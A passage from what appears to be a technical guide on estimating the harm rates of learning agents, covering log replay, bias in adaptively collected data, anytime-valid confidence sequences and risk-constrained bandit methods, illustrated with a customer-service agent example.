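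Replaying all 10,000 rounds this way would take about a million rows, and collecting them would cause about 1,550 harms. If the logging policy had chosen uniformly at random, 30,000 rows would be enough, but collecting those would cause about 260 harms, more than twice as many as letting the agent learn live. So replay makes most sense when the log already exists, or when the developer wants to compare many learning rules on the same log.

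### Getting more from each row

*Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that also uses the rejected rows. Rejection sampling only determines which rows enter the learner's history. Every row the evaluator reads, kept or not, contributes to a doubly robust estimate of how the learner's current policy performs. The method can also accept more rows than strict unbiasedness allows, and a setting, q, controls how many.

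They tested it on 40,000 news documents, where the action was to choose a topic and a wrong topic counted as a loss. The learner updated after every 15 documents until it had seen 300. Plain rejection sampling could build only one run of 300 steps from about 32,000 logged rows, and no run of 500 steps.

| Method | Typical error in the estimated loss rate |
|---|---|
| Fitted model alone | 3.3 points |
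| Plain rejection sampling | 1.8 points |
| New method, q = 0.01 | 0.9 points |
| New method, q = 0.1 | 9.5 points |

Accepting slightly more rows than plain rejection sampling halved the error, but accepting many more made it five times as large. A wrongly accepted row changes what the learner does next, so the bias can build up over a run. Dudík and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the bias in the average loss, and this bound grows with the number of steps. If each step adds a bias of at most 0.001, the bound after 300 steps is about 15 percentage points. The measured bias at q = 0.01 was much smaller, roughly 0.65 points, but still about four times the logging policy's harm rate of 0.155% in the worked example.

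The same method supports a narrower conclusion from a single pass through the log. Its estimate converges on the average performance of the snapshots the learner passed through, weighted roughly by how many rows the evaluator read at each one. A developer could use this to estimate the average risk of the snapshots along one path of learning, but not the risk along other paths the learner might have taken.

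### Learning in a world that changes

Discarding rows also makes a changing environment seem to change faster. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, point out that a news article stays active for a few hours to two days. If there are 20 articles, a replayed learner sees only a twentieth of the readers before the article disappears, as if time were running 20 times faster. A longer log doesn't help, because the additional rows come from later days with different articles.

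This favours simple algorithms that learn fast over better ones that learn slowly. Nicol and his co-authors think this is the most likely reason why an algorithm that ignored readers' profiles won a contest scored by replay. A safety evaluation could similarly miss a slow learner's harmful habits if they take longer to form than the replay lasts.

One remedy is the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for resampling data. The evaluator draws rows from the log at random, putting each one back, until it has a dataset K times as long as the log. It replays the learner on several such datasets and averages the results. It also adds a little random noise to the situations so that the learner does not overfit to repeated rows.

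In simulated tests, the bootstrap's error fell much faster than plain replay's as the log grew. The bootstrap was also more accurate on about 630 short portions of Yahoo data, although the "true" click rates there were averages from replays on more data, not measurements from live use. Nicol and colleagues prove their guarantees only for fixed policies and acknowledge that the proof does not hold while an algorithm is still learning.

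The bootstrap has a more basic weakness for rare harms. If none of the logged rounds of C happened to end in harm, every resampled dataset would also show C as harmless, and the close agreement between replays would make that result look certain.

### Agents that take several steps

Replay as described so far treats each row as a separate decision. In a longer task, an action also affects which state the agent reaches next, so the evaluator has to supply the next state as well as the outcome. Mandel and colleagues developed three ways to do this.

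The queue-based evaluator sorts the log into one queue for each state-action pair. When the agent takes an action, the evaluator removes the next entry from the matching queue and returns the logged outcome and next state. Unused entries stay available. Per-state rejection sampling has one queue for each state and accepts entries at rates that reproduce the agent's current action probabilities. Per-episode rejection sampling accepts or rejects whole episodes and restores the agent to its earlier condition after a rejection.

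| Evaluator | Needs the logging probabilities | Needs a complete description of each state |
|---|---|---|
| Queue-based | No | Yes |
| Per-state rejection | Yes | Yes |
| Per-episode rejection | Yes | No |

The queue-based and per-state evaluators stop when they reach an empty queue. If they instead abandoned the episode and started another, the agent would see too few of the states that the log covers badly. Stopping also introduces bias, because some runs last longer than others. Suppose a learner has an even chance of settling on A or on C in the worked example. After about 100 steps, the runs that settled on C have used up their queue, so the only runs left at step 1,000 are those that settled on A. Their harm rate is 0.1%, while the true average over both kinds of run is 1.05%.

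Mandel and colleagues removed this bias from the per-episode method by giving every episode the same chance of acceptance. Any estimate the revised method produces is unbiased, but the method accepted hardly any episodes in most of their experiments.

One experiment used SixArms, a small simulated problem, to compare per-state rejection sampling with a simulator fitted to 100 logged episodes. The agent used posterior sampling, which means it drew one hypothesis from its current beliefs and acted as if it were true. The simulator's estimates were accurate at first but soon became very poor, showing the agent learning much faster than it really did. If the log held only one outcome for an action, the simulator produced that outcome every time. Per-state rejection sampling was much more accurate, but it stopped when it ran out of data.

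They also used data from 11,550 players of Treefrog Treasure, an educational game about fractions. The agent chose the difficulty of the exercises, and its reward depended on whether players improved and kept playing. With four decisions per player and an agent that randomised among ten hypotheses, per-episode rejection sampling could simulate learning from about 261 players on average, and the per-state version from about 174, so only around 2% of the log was usable for testing the learner.

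Longer episodes reversed the ranking. On RiverSwim, a simulated problem with six states and 20 steps per episode, the per-episode method accepted only a few of 10,000 episodes, while the other two got through many more. The results also depended on whether the evaluator had access to the agent's action probabilities. Mandel and colleagues tested a random agent that behaved exactly like the logging policy. The per-episode method accepted none of the 10,000 episodes when the evaluator had only the agent's chosen actions, but accepted all of them when it had the probabilities. A developer who plans to use these methods should therefore have the agent report its action probabilities.

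### Situations that never repeat

Keeping a queue for each state works only if states recur. A camera image or a customer's message almost never appears twice, so nearly every queue would be empty. In *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to group similar observations into a limited number of underlying states. The evaluator then uses one queue per group, while the learner still sees the original observations.

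The test used a grid of 25 cells in which the agent saw only its exact coordinates, and a log of a million random moves. The learner was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With the learned groups, a typical simulation ran for 16 rounds of 5,000 steps, compared with 17 rounds with the true cells, and closely followed the real learning curve. Simulations that ignored either the groups or the action probabilities lasted all 50 rounds but had more than five times the error.

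The network sometimes merged cells that were not next to each other, so a simulated agent could jump across the grid. A separate experiment showed that even perfect grouping can fail. Tang and colleagues added a counter to each observation that cycled through 32 values, like a time of day. Grouping by cell ignored the counter, so the counter could jump from 1 to 20 in a single step, which made the simulation inaccurate. They fixed this by handling the counter separately, but they first had to specify for the evaluator which part of the observation was the counter.

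Language-model agents are even harder to evaluate from logged data because their actions are long pieces of text. Suppose a new policy could make any token (a word or part of a word) up to 10% more likely than the logging policy did. For a reply of 200 tokens, the probability ratio could be as high as 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The unbiased per-episode method would then accept about one reply in 190 million. A developer could instead match only the type of action, such as A, B or C, and ignore the wording. This would be valid only if the wording did not affect the outcome or what the customer did next.

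### What replay cannot supply

Replay can't produce a kind of harm that the log doesn't contain. If the learner starts choosing to close accounts, an action missing from the log, the queue-based evaluator reaches an empty queue and stops, which at least alerts the developer. Plain replay discards the row and continues. If the learner would close accounts only for certain customers, those customers disappear from the simulation, and the result applies only to a learner that never meets them.

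The log often covers the late stages of learning worst. In Tang and colleagues' grid, the log consisted of random moves, which stayed mostly near the start and seldom reached the goal. A successful learner spends more time near the goal as it improves, so the log contains less data about the places it visits.

The log also records how people behaved under the earlier policy, and they may behave differently under a new one. Li and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem at Yahoo, where live visitors often saw the same article repeatedly and may have become less likely to click on it. They adjusted for this by counting consecutive views of an article as one visit. Deliberate reactions are harder to correct for. If fraudsters discover that the customer-service agent edits accounts on request, more of them will contact it, and C's harm rate will rise above 2%. The log contains only the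 people who contacted the earlier system, so replay can't show how many fraudsters the new agent would attract.

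## How does the evidence change when the agent chooses the data?

A running agent gives the developer data that no old log contains, showing what happens when this agent edits accounts for the people who contact it. But the agent uses its early results to choose which actions to try next, so those results also determine how much data each action gets. This can bias ordinary averages and make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable.

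### An agent that gets two tries

Suppose an action causes harm with probability p = 10%. An agent tries it once and may try it a second time. The developer estimates the harm rate by dividing harms by tries.

Take first an agent that tries again only if the first try was harmless. If the first try causes harm, the agent stops and the estimate is 100%. Otherwise it tries again, and the estimate is 50% if the second try causes harm and zero if it doesn't. The expected estimate is

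p × 1 + (1 − p) × p/2 = p(3 − p)/2 = 14.5%.

Now suppose the harmful event also pays, so that the agent tries again only after a harm. A harmless first try leaves the estimate at zero. After a harmful one, the estimate averages (1 + p)/2, or 55%. The expected estimate is

p × (1 + p)/2 = 5.5%.

The true rate is 10% in both cases. A second try tends to pull an extreme first result back towards the truth. Stopping after a harm leaves the agent's worst results uncorrected, while stopping after a harmless try leaves its best ones uncorrected.

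The customer-service agent's record could make editing accounts look more dangerous or safer than it is. If customers who lose money leave low ratings, the agent edits fewer accounts after a harm, and editing looks too dangerous. But an impostor who has just gained access to someone else's account may well leave five stars. The agent then edits more accounts, and editing looks too safe. This bias would disappear if ratings were unrelated to harm.

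Dividing total harms by total tries is more reliable than averaging each agent's rate. On average, a thousand separate agents of the first kind would cause 190 harms in 1,900 tries, and a thousand of the second kind would cause 110 harms in 1,100 tries. Both rates are 10%. A developer whose agent keeps a separate memory for each user can therefore remove most of the bias by pooling harms and tries across many users. A developer with one agent that learns from everyone can't do this, because there is only one ratio.

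*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a general form of this result for rewards. The proof assumes that, other things being equal, a higher average reward for an action never makes the agent less likely to pick it. It also assumes that when the agent doesn't pick an action, that action's results don't affect its choice among the others. Under these assumptions, the average reward recorded for every action, including the best one, is in expectation at or below its true average. The proof covers several common bandit algorithms, and the paper extends it to posterior sampling.

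The bias does not always fade with time. In simulations, an agent that always took the action with the best average so far kept underestimating the best action, because it sometimes abandoned that action after an unlucky start. An algorithm that accounted for uncertainty soon returned to the best action, and the bias for that action quickly approached zero.

### When no action is clearly best

Bias is only part of the problem, because the usual confidence interval also assumes that estimation errors are normally distributed. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows that this assumption can fail, however much data there is, when an agent acts on a batch of users at a time and updates between batches.

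For example, an agent might use posterior sampling to choose between two equally good actions. It splits the first batch evenly between them. In the second batch, it picks each action with the probability that the action is better, given the first batch's results. Because the actions are equally good, that probability depends entirely on luck. With a large first batch, the probability is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enlarging the batch doesn't change this. The number of times the agent tries each action therefore stays random and linked to early luck, and the difference between the two actions' average results does not approach a normal distribution.

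When one option is clearly better, the agent's choices become predictable and the ordinary confidence interval works in large samples. When options tie exactly, which is rare in practice, the interval misses the true value too often. Zhang and colleagues find that this also happens when the difference between options is small relative to the noise. For any batch size, some non-zero difference is small enough to cause this problem.

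They solve this by analysing each batch separately. Within a batch, the earlier data has already fixed the probability of each action, so ordinary theory applies. The developer computes the difference between the actions in each batch and divides it by its standard error. The developer then adds up these values and divides the sum by the square root of the number of batches. With large batches, the result is approximately standard normal, even if the actions are tied.

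This method estimates the difference between two actions, but a safety case usually needs the harm rate itself. The method also needs batches large enough for the normal approximation to work. A batch with 25 rounds of C, the account-editing action with a 2% harm rate, has about a 60% chance of containing no harm.

### How slowly the bias shrinks

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the size of the bias for UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm whose name stands for "upper confidence bound". UCB1 tries every action once. At each later step t, it scores each action as

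average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that action, and takes the action with the highest score. At step 1,000, an action with 100 tries gets a bonus of 0.37 and one with ten tries gets 1.18. The bonus gives neglected actions another chance.

For actions tied for best, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces it by less than a third. The bias shrinks at the same rate for clearly worse actions, but UCB1 tries them so seldom that Wang and colleagues consider the small sample a bigger problem. When there is a single best action, the bias for that action is negligible.

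In an example with three tied actions, they calculate that a one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly concludes that an action's average is below a given value 6.8% of the time after 1,000 steps, and still about 6.6% of the time after 10,000. Errors in the two tails nearly cancel in a two-sided test, but a safety claim is usually one-sided, because the developer wants to show that the harm rate is below a limit. The underestimate makes that claim succeed too often if harm increases reward, and makes it harder to establish if harm reduces reward. The calculation assumes normally distributed rewards and keeps only the largest error term, so it is a rough guide for rare yes-or-no harms.

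More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret, the reward lost over time compared with always taking the best action. In this family of algorithms, halving the bias in standard errors requires about four times the regret. If the inferior actions are also the harmful ones, the extra exploration that makes the estimate more accurate also harms more people.

### Weighting by the agent's own probabilities

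Another correction uses the importance weights from off-policy evaluation. An adaptive agent's probabilities change from round to round, so each outcome's weight must use the probability that applied when the agent acted. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes this as the standard approach for adaptive designs. A doubly robust version adds predictions from a model, which must use only earlier data.

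To see how this works, let the agent in the two-try example behave less predictably. It makes a second try with probability 90% after a harmless first try and 10% after a harmful one. The ordinary average is then 13.6% in expectation. The weighted estimate is

½ (y₁ + y₂/e₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, and e₂ is the probability of making the second try. If the agent doesn't make it, the second term is zero. After a harmful first try, a second try happens one time in ten and counts ten times, so the second term averages 10% whatever happened first. The whole estimate therefore averages 10%, the true rate. It is also very noisy. In one run in a thousand, the agent causes harm, tries again and causes harm again, and the estimated harm rate is 550%.

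Weighting can't fix the original example, because an agent that never tries again after a harm has zero probability of making a second try. UCB1 has the same problem because its past results determine its next action, so every probability is 0 or 1. Posterior sampling randomises, though its probabilities can be hard to compute. The reasons for randomising and storing the probabilities therefore also apply when choosing a learning rule.

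The weights grow as the agent chooses an action less often. If the agent picks an action half the time for 100 rounds and 1% of the time for the next 100, the later rounds contribute about 98% of the variance in the weighted estimate. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) applies a second set of weights that limits each round's contribution to the variance. For example, multiplying each round's term by the square root of the action's probability makes the variances roughly equal, and dividing by the sum of these multipliers restores the estimate's scale. The resulting estimate has lower variance and is approximately normal in large samples.

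Zhang and colleagues compared this adaptive weighting with their batchwise method in 100,000 simulated experiments, using batches of 25 and giving each of two actions at least a 10% chance of being chosen. The batchwise method had more reliable error rates up to about 300 observations. With 500 or more, both were reliable, and adaptive weighting was slightly better at detecting real differences. When the general level of reward drifted between batches, only the batchwise method still had a guarantee.

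The choice also depends on what the developer has recorded. Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright (2025), in *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data*, note that the weighting methods need a known data-collection algorithm, while other methods correct the bias without knowing it. In their own simulation with 950 adaptively chosen observations, there was little bias (an average error of −0.07 standard errors), but the intervals contained the true value less often than they should at every confidence level shown.

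### Looking more than once

Developers of a running agent will check its harm rate as data arrives. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. If developers compute the interval repeatedly as the sample grows, the chance that at least one interval will miss the true value is higher than 5%.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates a school trial of a treatment with no effect. The analyst checks the results after every ten pairs of pupils, up to 1,000 pairs. In 37.6% of the simulated trials, the ordinary 95% interval excluded the true value on at least one of the 100 checks. With no limit on the sample size, the chance of such an error reaches 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that the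 data alone may not reveal the problem, because one needs to know the rule that decided when to stop collecting.

The zero-harm bound fails in the same way. At a true harm rate of 1%, a planned test of 299 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no harm. A developer who restarts the count after each harm will eventually get 299 harmless trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. The same happens if the developer makes an ineffective fix after each harm and tests again.

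If the developer can commit to a few planned checks, they can use group-sequential designs from clinical trials, which set stricter limits for each check. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, suits continuous monitoring. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that no interval ever excludes the true value, so the developer can look at the results and stop at any time.

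### Building a bound from bets

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, derive their intervals from an imaginary sceptic who bets against a claimed value. For a single action with a constant harm rate, the argument runs as follows:

1. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the harm rate is lower than some value v.
2. Before each try, she chooses a stake λ using only past results. The try multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(v − y), where y is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. She never stakes more than she has.
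3. If the true rate is v, then v − y averages zero and the bet is fair. Whatever has happened so far, her expected wealth after the next try equals her present wealth. A process with this property is a martingale.
4. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20.
5. The developer therefore rules out v if her wealth reaches 20. Higher rates go too, since the bets lose money on average if the true rate is above v.

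If the sceptic stakes everything on each try, every harmless result divides her wealth by 1 − v. Her wealth reaches 20 after n harmless tries if (1 − v)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is the zero-harm bound. So a developer may compute that bound at any point before the first harm. The first harm leaves the sceptic with nothing, and restarting the count after that amounts to giving her new money.

A more cautious sceptic who risks half her wealth on each try can keep betting after a harm. When she bets against a harm rate of 1%, each harmless try adds about 0.5% to her wealth and each harm halves it.

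| Harms seen | Total tries to rule out 1% in one planned test | Total tries when staking half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 595 |
| 1 | 473 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | 872 |

Lin and colleagues say that intervals that stay valid whenever the data are checked are often much wider than those based on a normal approximation, although they need weaker assumptions. A bad strategy for the bets used to build such an interval makes it wider, so more data are needed to narrow it, but the interval is still valid.

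The argument also holds if the agent chooses when to try the action. The sceptic's wealth stays the same while the agent does something else, and the next bet is fair whatever made the agent return to the action. The argument needs no weights, so it works even for UCB1. But it requires the harm rate to be the same at each try. If the agent learns which customers want their accounts edited, C's harm rate may change depending on which customers the agent selects.

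### Policies the agent has never run

Karampatziakis and colleagues extend the bets to a target policy that has not yet acted. The sceptic bets on logged outcomes multiplied by their importance weights. These weighted outcomes average to the target policy's true value. To get an upper bound on harm, she bets on the weighted *harmless* outcomes.

A proposed use of confidence sequences is "gated deployment". The current policy keeps serving users while the developer computes a confidence sequence for the difference in performance between a new policy and the current one. The new policy takes over only if the sequence rules out that the new policy is worse.

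One test used images of handwritten digits, where an action was a guess at the digit. The current policy gave every guess at least a 1% chance, so no weight exceeded 100. The new policy's accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher. The offline method needed 657 logged guesses, averaged over five runs, to establish with 99% confidence that the new policy was better. A live comparison needed 440 guesses, 220 from each policy. The offline method needed more guesses but never used the new policy, while the live comparison would have used it 220 times even if it had been the worse one.

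This version assumes the current policy stays fixed. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes that restriction, so a developer can evaluate a fixed target policy while the agent that gathers the data continues to learn. Each weight uses the agent's probability of choosing the action at that moment. The method doesn't need a known upper limit on the weights, but the agent must give a positive probability to every action the target policy might take, which excludes UCB1.

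They also allow risks to drift over time, in which case the confidence sequence covers the average risk so far. The result shows what would have happened under the target policy from the beginning only if the drift doesn't depend on the agent's own actions. This condition would fail if fraudsters contacted the agent because it edits accounts on request.

With all weights set to 1, a confidence sequence of this kind can also track the average risk of the agent's own snapshots. That average can lag far behind the current risk, so even a valid interval for it may give little warning about the next interaction. If the customer-service agent switches entirely to C after 5,000 rounds, its average risk at round 5,500 is about 0.32%, while its current snapshot has a risk of 2%.

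### Testers who choose the next test

The same problems arise before release if testers use early results to decide what to test next. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing among many finished policies when live trials are limited.

Their method first feeds an off-policy estimate for every candidate policy into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each policy an estimated value and an uncertainty. The model assumes that policies that take similar actions in the logged situations earn similar rewards, so a trial of one policy also changes the estimates for others like it. The method scores each policy by its estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty, much as UCB1 does, then runs the highest-scoring policy once and updates the model. When the trials run out, it recommends the policy with the best estimate.

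The experiments covered 16 simulated control tasks and Atari games, with up to 256 candidate policies per task. The method soon found better policies than either off-policy estimates alone or live trials spread evenly across the candidates.

These results concern finding a policy with high reward, and the method's main assumption is weaker for rare harms. The model treats two policies as almost identical if they agree in 99% of logged situations, even if one closes customers' accounts in the other 1%. A good result for the safe policy would then raise the model's estimate of the dangerous one too.

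Testers who look for failures can underestimate how often they occur. Suppose two families of prompts each produce a harmful answer 10% of the time. A tester tries each family once, then tries once more whichever produced harm, or the first family if the results are equal. Nie and colleagues' formula gives expected harm rates in the tester's record of 9.55% for the first family and 5.95% for the second. Both are below the true 10% because harm is the reward for this tester.

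The overall rate, by contrast, can be too high. If one family causes harm 10% of the time and another 0.1%, and testers run 90% of their tests on the worse one, about 9% of tests will end in harm. If the worse family makes up 1% of real use, the rate in deployment would be about 0.2%. The developer can correct for the mix by weighting each family by its share of real use, but this does not correct the underestimate within each family.

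Testers can randomise their choices and record the probabilities, or compute a confidence sequence for each family. It is simpler to hold out data for the final measurement, as Nie and colleagues do as one way to remove the bias. Testers could search however they like, then run the chosen policy on a fixed number of fresh trials drawn from the expected use. If none of these trials causes harm, the zero-harm bound applies, no matter how many tests came before.

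## How do posterior sampling and bandit methods handle risk while they explore?

An agent that learns from its own actions has to try some of them before it knows how risky they are. Its choices bias the data it collects and determine how many people it exposes to actions it knows little about. Standard bandit methods are designed to keep regret low, but regret measures only lost reward. A harmful action that earns a high reward adds nothing to it, so researchers have added separate limits on risk, which differ greatly in what they guarantee.

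### Updating beliefs and drawing a hypothesis

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, represents the agent's uncertainty as a probability distribution over hypotheses. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match the agent's current beliefs.
2. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the outcome and update the beliefs using Bayes' rule.

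Suppose the customer-service agent in the worked example earns a reward for each satisfied customer. It starts by treating every satisfaction rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After an action has led to s satisfied and f dissatisfied customers, the agent's belief about that action's satisfaction rate follows Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

If action A has satisfied 60 customers out of 100 and action C has satisfied 3 out of 5, both have a 60% success rate, but the agent is much less certain about C. It draws a possible success rate for each action from its posterior and takes the action with the higher draw, which is C about 46% of the time. If C's record later stands at 50 out of 100, the agent chooses C only about 8% of the time. The agent therefore explores an action while it might still be the best, and gradually stops as evidence builds up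 against it.

In tasks with several steps, each hypothesis is a model of how actions change the situation. The agent samples a model at the start of each episode, works out the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends.

### Why a draw is not a limit on risk

A developer might use the same kind of draw to check for harm. Suppose the agent started with a uniform prior for the harm rate of C, which edits customers' accounts, and has since used C 20 times without harm. Its posterior is now Beta(1, 21), so the probability that the rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)²¹. The mean is 1/22, or about 4.5%, and the 95% upper limit is about 13%. The 20 harmless uses are very weak evidence that the harm rate is below 1%, but a random draw from the posterior still falls below 1% about 19% of the time.

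If the agent made a new draw for each customer and used C whenever the draw fell below 1%, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the next ten draws permitted C. A check against the 95% upper limit would block C every time.

The result also depends on the prior. A Beta(1, 99) prior is equivalent to adding 98 imaginary harmless uses to the uniform prior. After the same 20 real uses, the upper limit would be 2.5% and a draw would fall below 1% about 70% of the time, even though C's true harm rate would still be 2%.

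Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, apply a check of this kind to video uploads at Facebook. Uploading at higher quality makes failure more likely, so they wanted to raise quality without letting reliability fall more than a set fraction, α, below the current system's. Their method, TS-ASC, draws one model and uses it to predict the reliability of each action and of the current system's choice. It then takes the action with the highest predicted quality among those that meet the constraint under that model. They don't prove that the chosen actions meet the real constraint.

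In tests on 1,000 synthetic problems with 100 actions each, TS-ASC eventually learned policies that met the constraint with high probability, but it occasionally broke the constraint at every setting of α. Daulton and colleagues attribute these violations to the randomness of the draws. A more cautious method that checked confidence bounds at each step always met the constraint, but it stayed close to the current policy and earned much less reward. A developer can add a safety margin by running TS-ASC with a stricter α than the application needs. This raises the average level of the protected outcome but doesn't rule out individual violations.

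### Permitting actions until the evidence rules them out

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows that judging safety by a posterior draw can make regret grow in proportion to time when the harm limit is a fixed number. Suppose the best safe action has a harm rate exactly at the limit. However much data the agent collects, its beliefs about that rate stay centred near the limit, so the draw lands above the limit in a constant share of rounds. The agent passes over its best safe action in those rounds.

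Posterior sampling can also treat an action slightly above the limit as safe. If an action has caused 11 harms in 1,000 uses and the prior was uniform, a draw from the posterior falls below the 1% limit about 30% of the time.

Chen and colleagues replace the draw with a low quantile of the agent's beliefs about the harm rate, a value that the rate very probably exceeds. The agent may use an action if this quantile is no higher than the limit, and it chooses among the permitted actions by posterior sampling on reward. The method uses lower quantiles over time, so it is unlikely to exclude a safe action by mistake. But it permits each action until there is strong evidence against that action. After 20 harmless uses of C, the quantile is zero and the agent may keep using C.

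The method therefore does not prevent violations. Chen and colleagues prove instead that the expected number of times the agent uses an unsafe action grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. For a closely related version that uses ordinary confidence bounds, the main term for an unsafe action with harm rate p and limit α is

ln T / d(p, α), where d(p, α) = p ln(p/α) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − α)).

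This applies when the unsafe action also earns the most reward, as C might if customers like it. With p = 2% and α = 1%, d is about 0.0039, so the formula gives about 2,350 uses of C and 47 harms over 10,000 rounds, and about 3,530 uses and 71 harms over a million. These figures are rough because the formula omits smaller terms. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, no method that learns well on every problem of this kind can use such an action much less often. An agent that starts with no other information has to cause dozens of harms to learn that C's harm rate is 2% and not 1%.

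A simulation study tested the methods using published results for a rheumatoid arthritis drug at five doses. The limit on infection risk was 21%, and the best dose within that limit was 75 mg. Over 50,000 simulated patients, the number of unsafe doses given stayed well within the theoretical bounds, and the version that used quantiles and posterior sampling did best.

Chen and colleagues chose the 21% limit partly to make the unsafe doses easier to detect. The 150 mg dose has an infection rate of 20.9%, so it would also be unsafe under a 20% limit. They estimate that the agent would need about 100,000 patients to give this dose to fewer than about a third of them.

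### Staying within the limit at every round

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) requires every action, including the first, to meet the limit. Suppose the customer-service agent chooses the size of a credit, and the risk rises in proportion to the size. Giving no credit is safe, and small credits carry little risk but still provide information about larger ones, so the agent can increase the size gradually.

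At each round, their method collects all the values of the unknown risk parameters that fit the data reasonably well. It permits an action only if the action would meet the limit under every one of those values. In symbols, an action x must satisfy

x · μ̂ + β‖x‖ ≤ limit,

where μ̂ is the best estimate of the risk parameters. The second term is a margin for uncertainty, and it is larger for kinds of action with little data. The agent uses posterior sampling only to estimate reward, so a lucky draw can't make an action count as safe.

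With high probability, no action in the whole run exceeds the risk limit. This guarantee requires the developer to know the limit and a safe starting action, and the agent to receive a measurement of risk, which may be noisy, after every action. The risk must also be linear, with known bounds on the parameters and the noise.

A, B and C don't offer this kind of gradual path, because using A more often provides no information about C, and C has no smaller version to try first. Chen and colleagues note that the method needs a continuous range of actions. A developer could create such a range by varying the *probability* of choosing C. An agent that chose C for 47% of customers and A for the rest would have an average harm rate of 1%, but each customer who got C would still face a 2% risk.

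Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, distinguish between hard and soft enforcement of a risk limit. They measure total excess risk by adding up the amount by which each action exceeds the limit. Actions within the limit count as zero, so an agent can't make up for an unsafe action by being more cautious later. Hard enforcement requires this total to stay at zero with high probability, and is possible only if the agent knows a safe action at the start. Soft enforcement requires only that the total grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

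Their approach, COLTS, randomly perturbs the estimates of both reward and risk, then finds the best action under the perturbed estimates. Because this action may be unsafe, the hard version, S-COLTS, moves it towards the known safe action:

chosen action = (1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × proposed action.

Here ρ is the largest fraction for which the estimated risk plus a margin for uncertainty stays within the limit. If the draw would lead the agent to give an $80 credit, but only credits up to $50 meet that condition, the agent gives $50.

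Under hard enforcement, the bound on regret contains the factor 1 + Δ/Γ, where Δ is how much less reward the safe action earns than the best one and Γ is how far the safe action's risk is below the limit. The factor grows as that risk approaches the limit, because the agent has less room to explore. With Δ = 0.4, the factor is 5 if Γ is 0.1 and 41 if Γ is 0.01.

The two soft versions don't need a known safe action. E-COLTS requires only that some action be strictly within the limit, and it adds a small amount of forced exploration. R-COLTS requires only that some action meet the limit. It makes several draws in each round and uses the one with the highest predicted reward. For both, the bound on total excess risk grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A run 100 times as long could have about ten times the total excess, but the average per round would be about a tenth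 as large.

Hard enforcement limits the snapshot risk of every policy the agent passes through, but an agent that never violates the limit can still cause harm. The limit applies to the average risk of an action, so an agent that always stayed at a limit of 1% would cause about 100 harms in 10,000 interactions. For a catastrophic harm, the developer would have to set the limit extremely low.

### Totals that can hide a bad stretch

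Many methods limit the total or average risk over a run. Chen and colleagues give the example of one action with a reward of 0.5 and no risk, and another with a reward of 1 that always causes harm. If the limit on average risk is 10%, the plan that earns the most reward within that limit uses the harmful action in a tenth of rounds.

Conservative bandits apply a running version of this rule to reward. At every point, the agent's total reward must stay above a fixed share of what a trusted baseline policy would have earned. If a developer applied a similar rule to harm, a good record would let the agent cause more harm later. With a running limit of 1%, an agent that chose A for 9,000 rounds could then choose C for 8,100 rounds, causing 162 expected harms, before its average harm rate reached the limit.

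Daulton and colleagues saw this effect when they adapted a conservative bandit to limit the total. At the looser settings of α, the bandit ended up with policies that broke the constraint on more than 40% of individual decisions.

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, extend posterior sampling with a cost limit to tasks with several steps. In each episode, their method, Safe PSRL, does the following:

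1. Draw a model of the environment from current beliefs.
2. Find the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for cost under that model.
3. Raise the penalty if the policy's predicted cost is above a tightened version of the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.
4. Run the policy for one episode and update the beliefs.

The tightening is strong at first and fades over time. Kalagarla and colleagues prove that the expected total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes there are. But their total is net, so episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. With a limit of 5, one episode with an expected cost of 10 followed by five with an expected cost of 4 each gives a net violation of zero, while Gangrade and Saligrama's measure would give 5.

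The developer doesn't need to supply a safe policy, but does need to know a cost level, below the limit, that some policy can achieve in every environment the prior allows. The guarantee also holds only on average across environments drawn from that prior.

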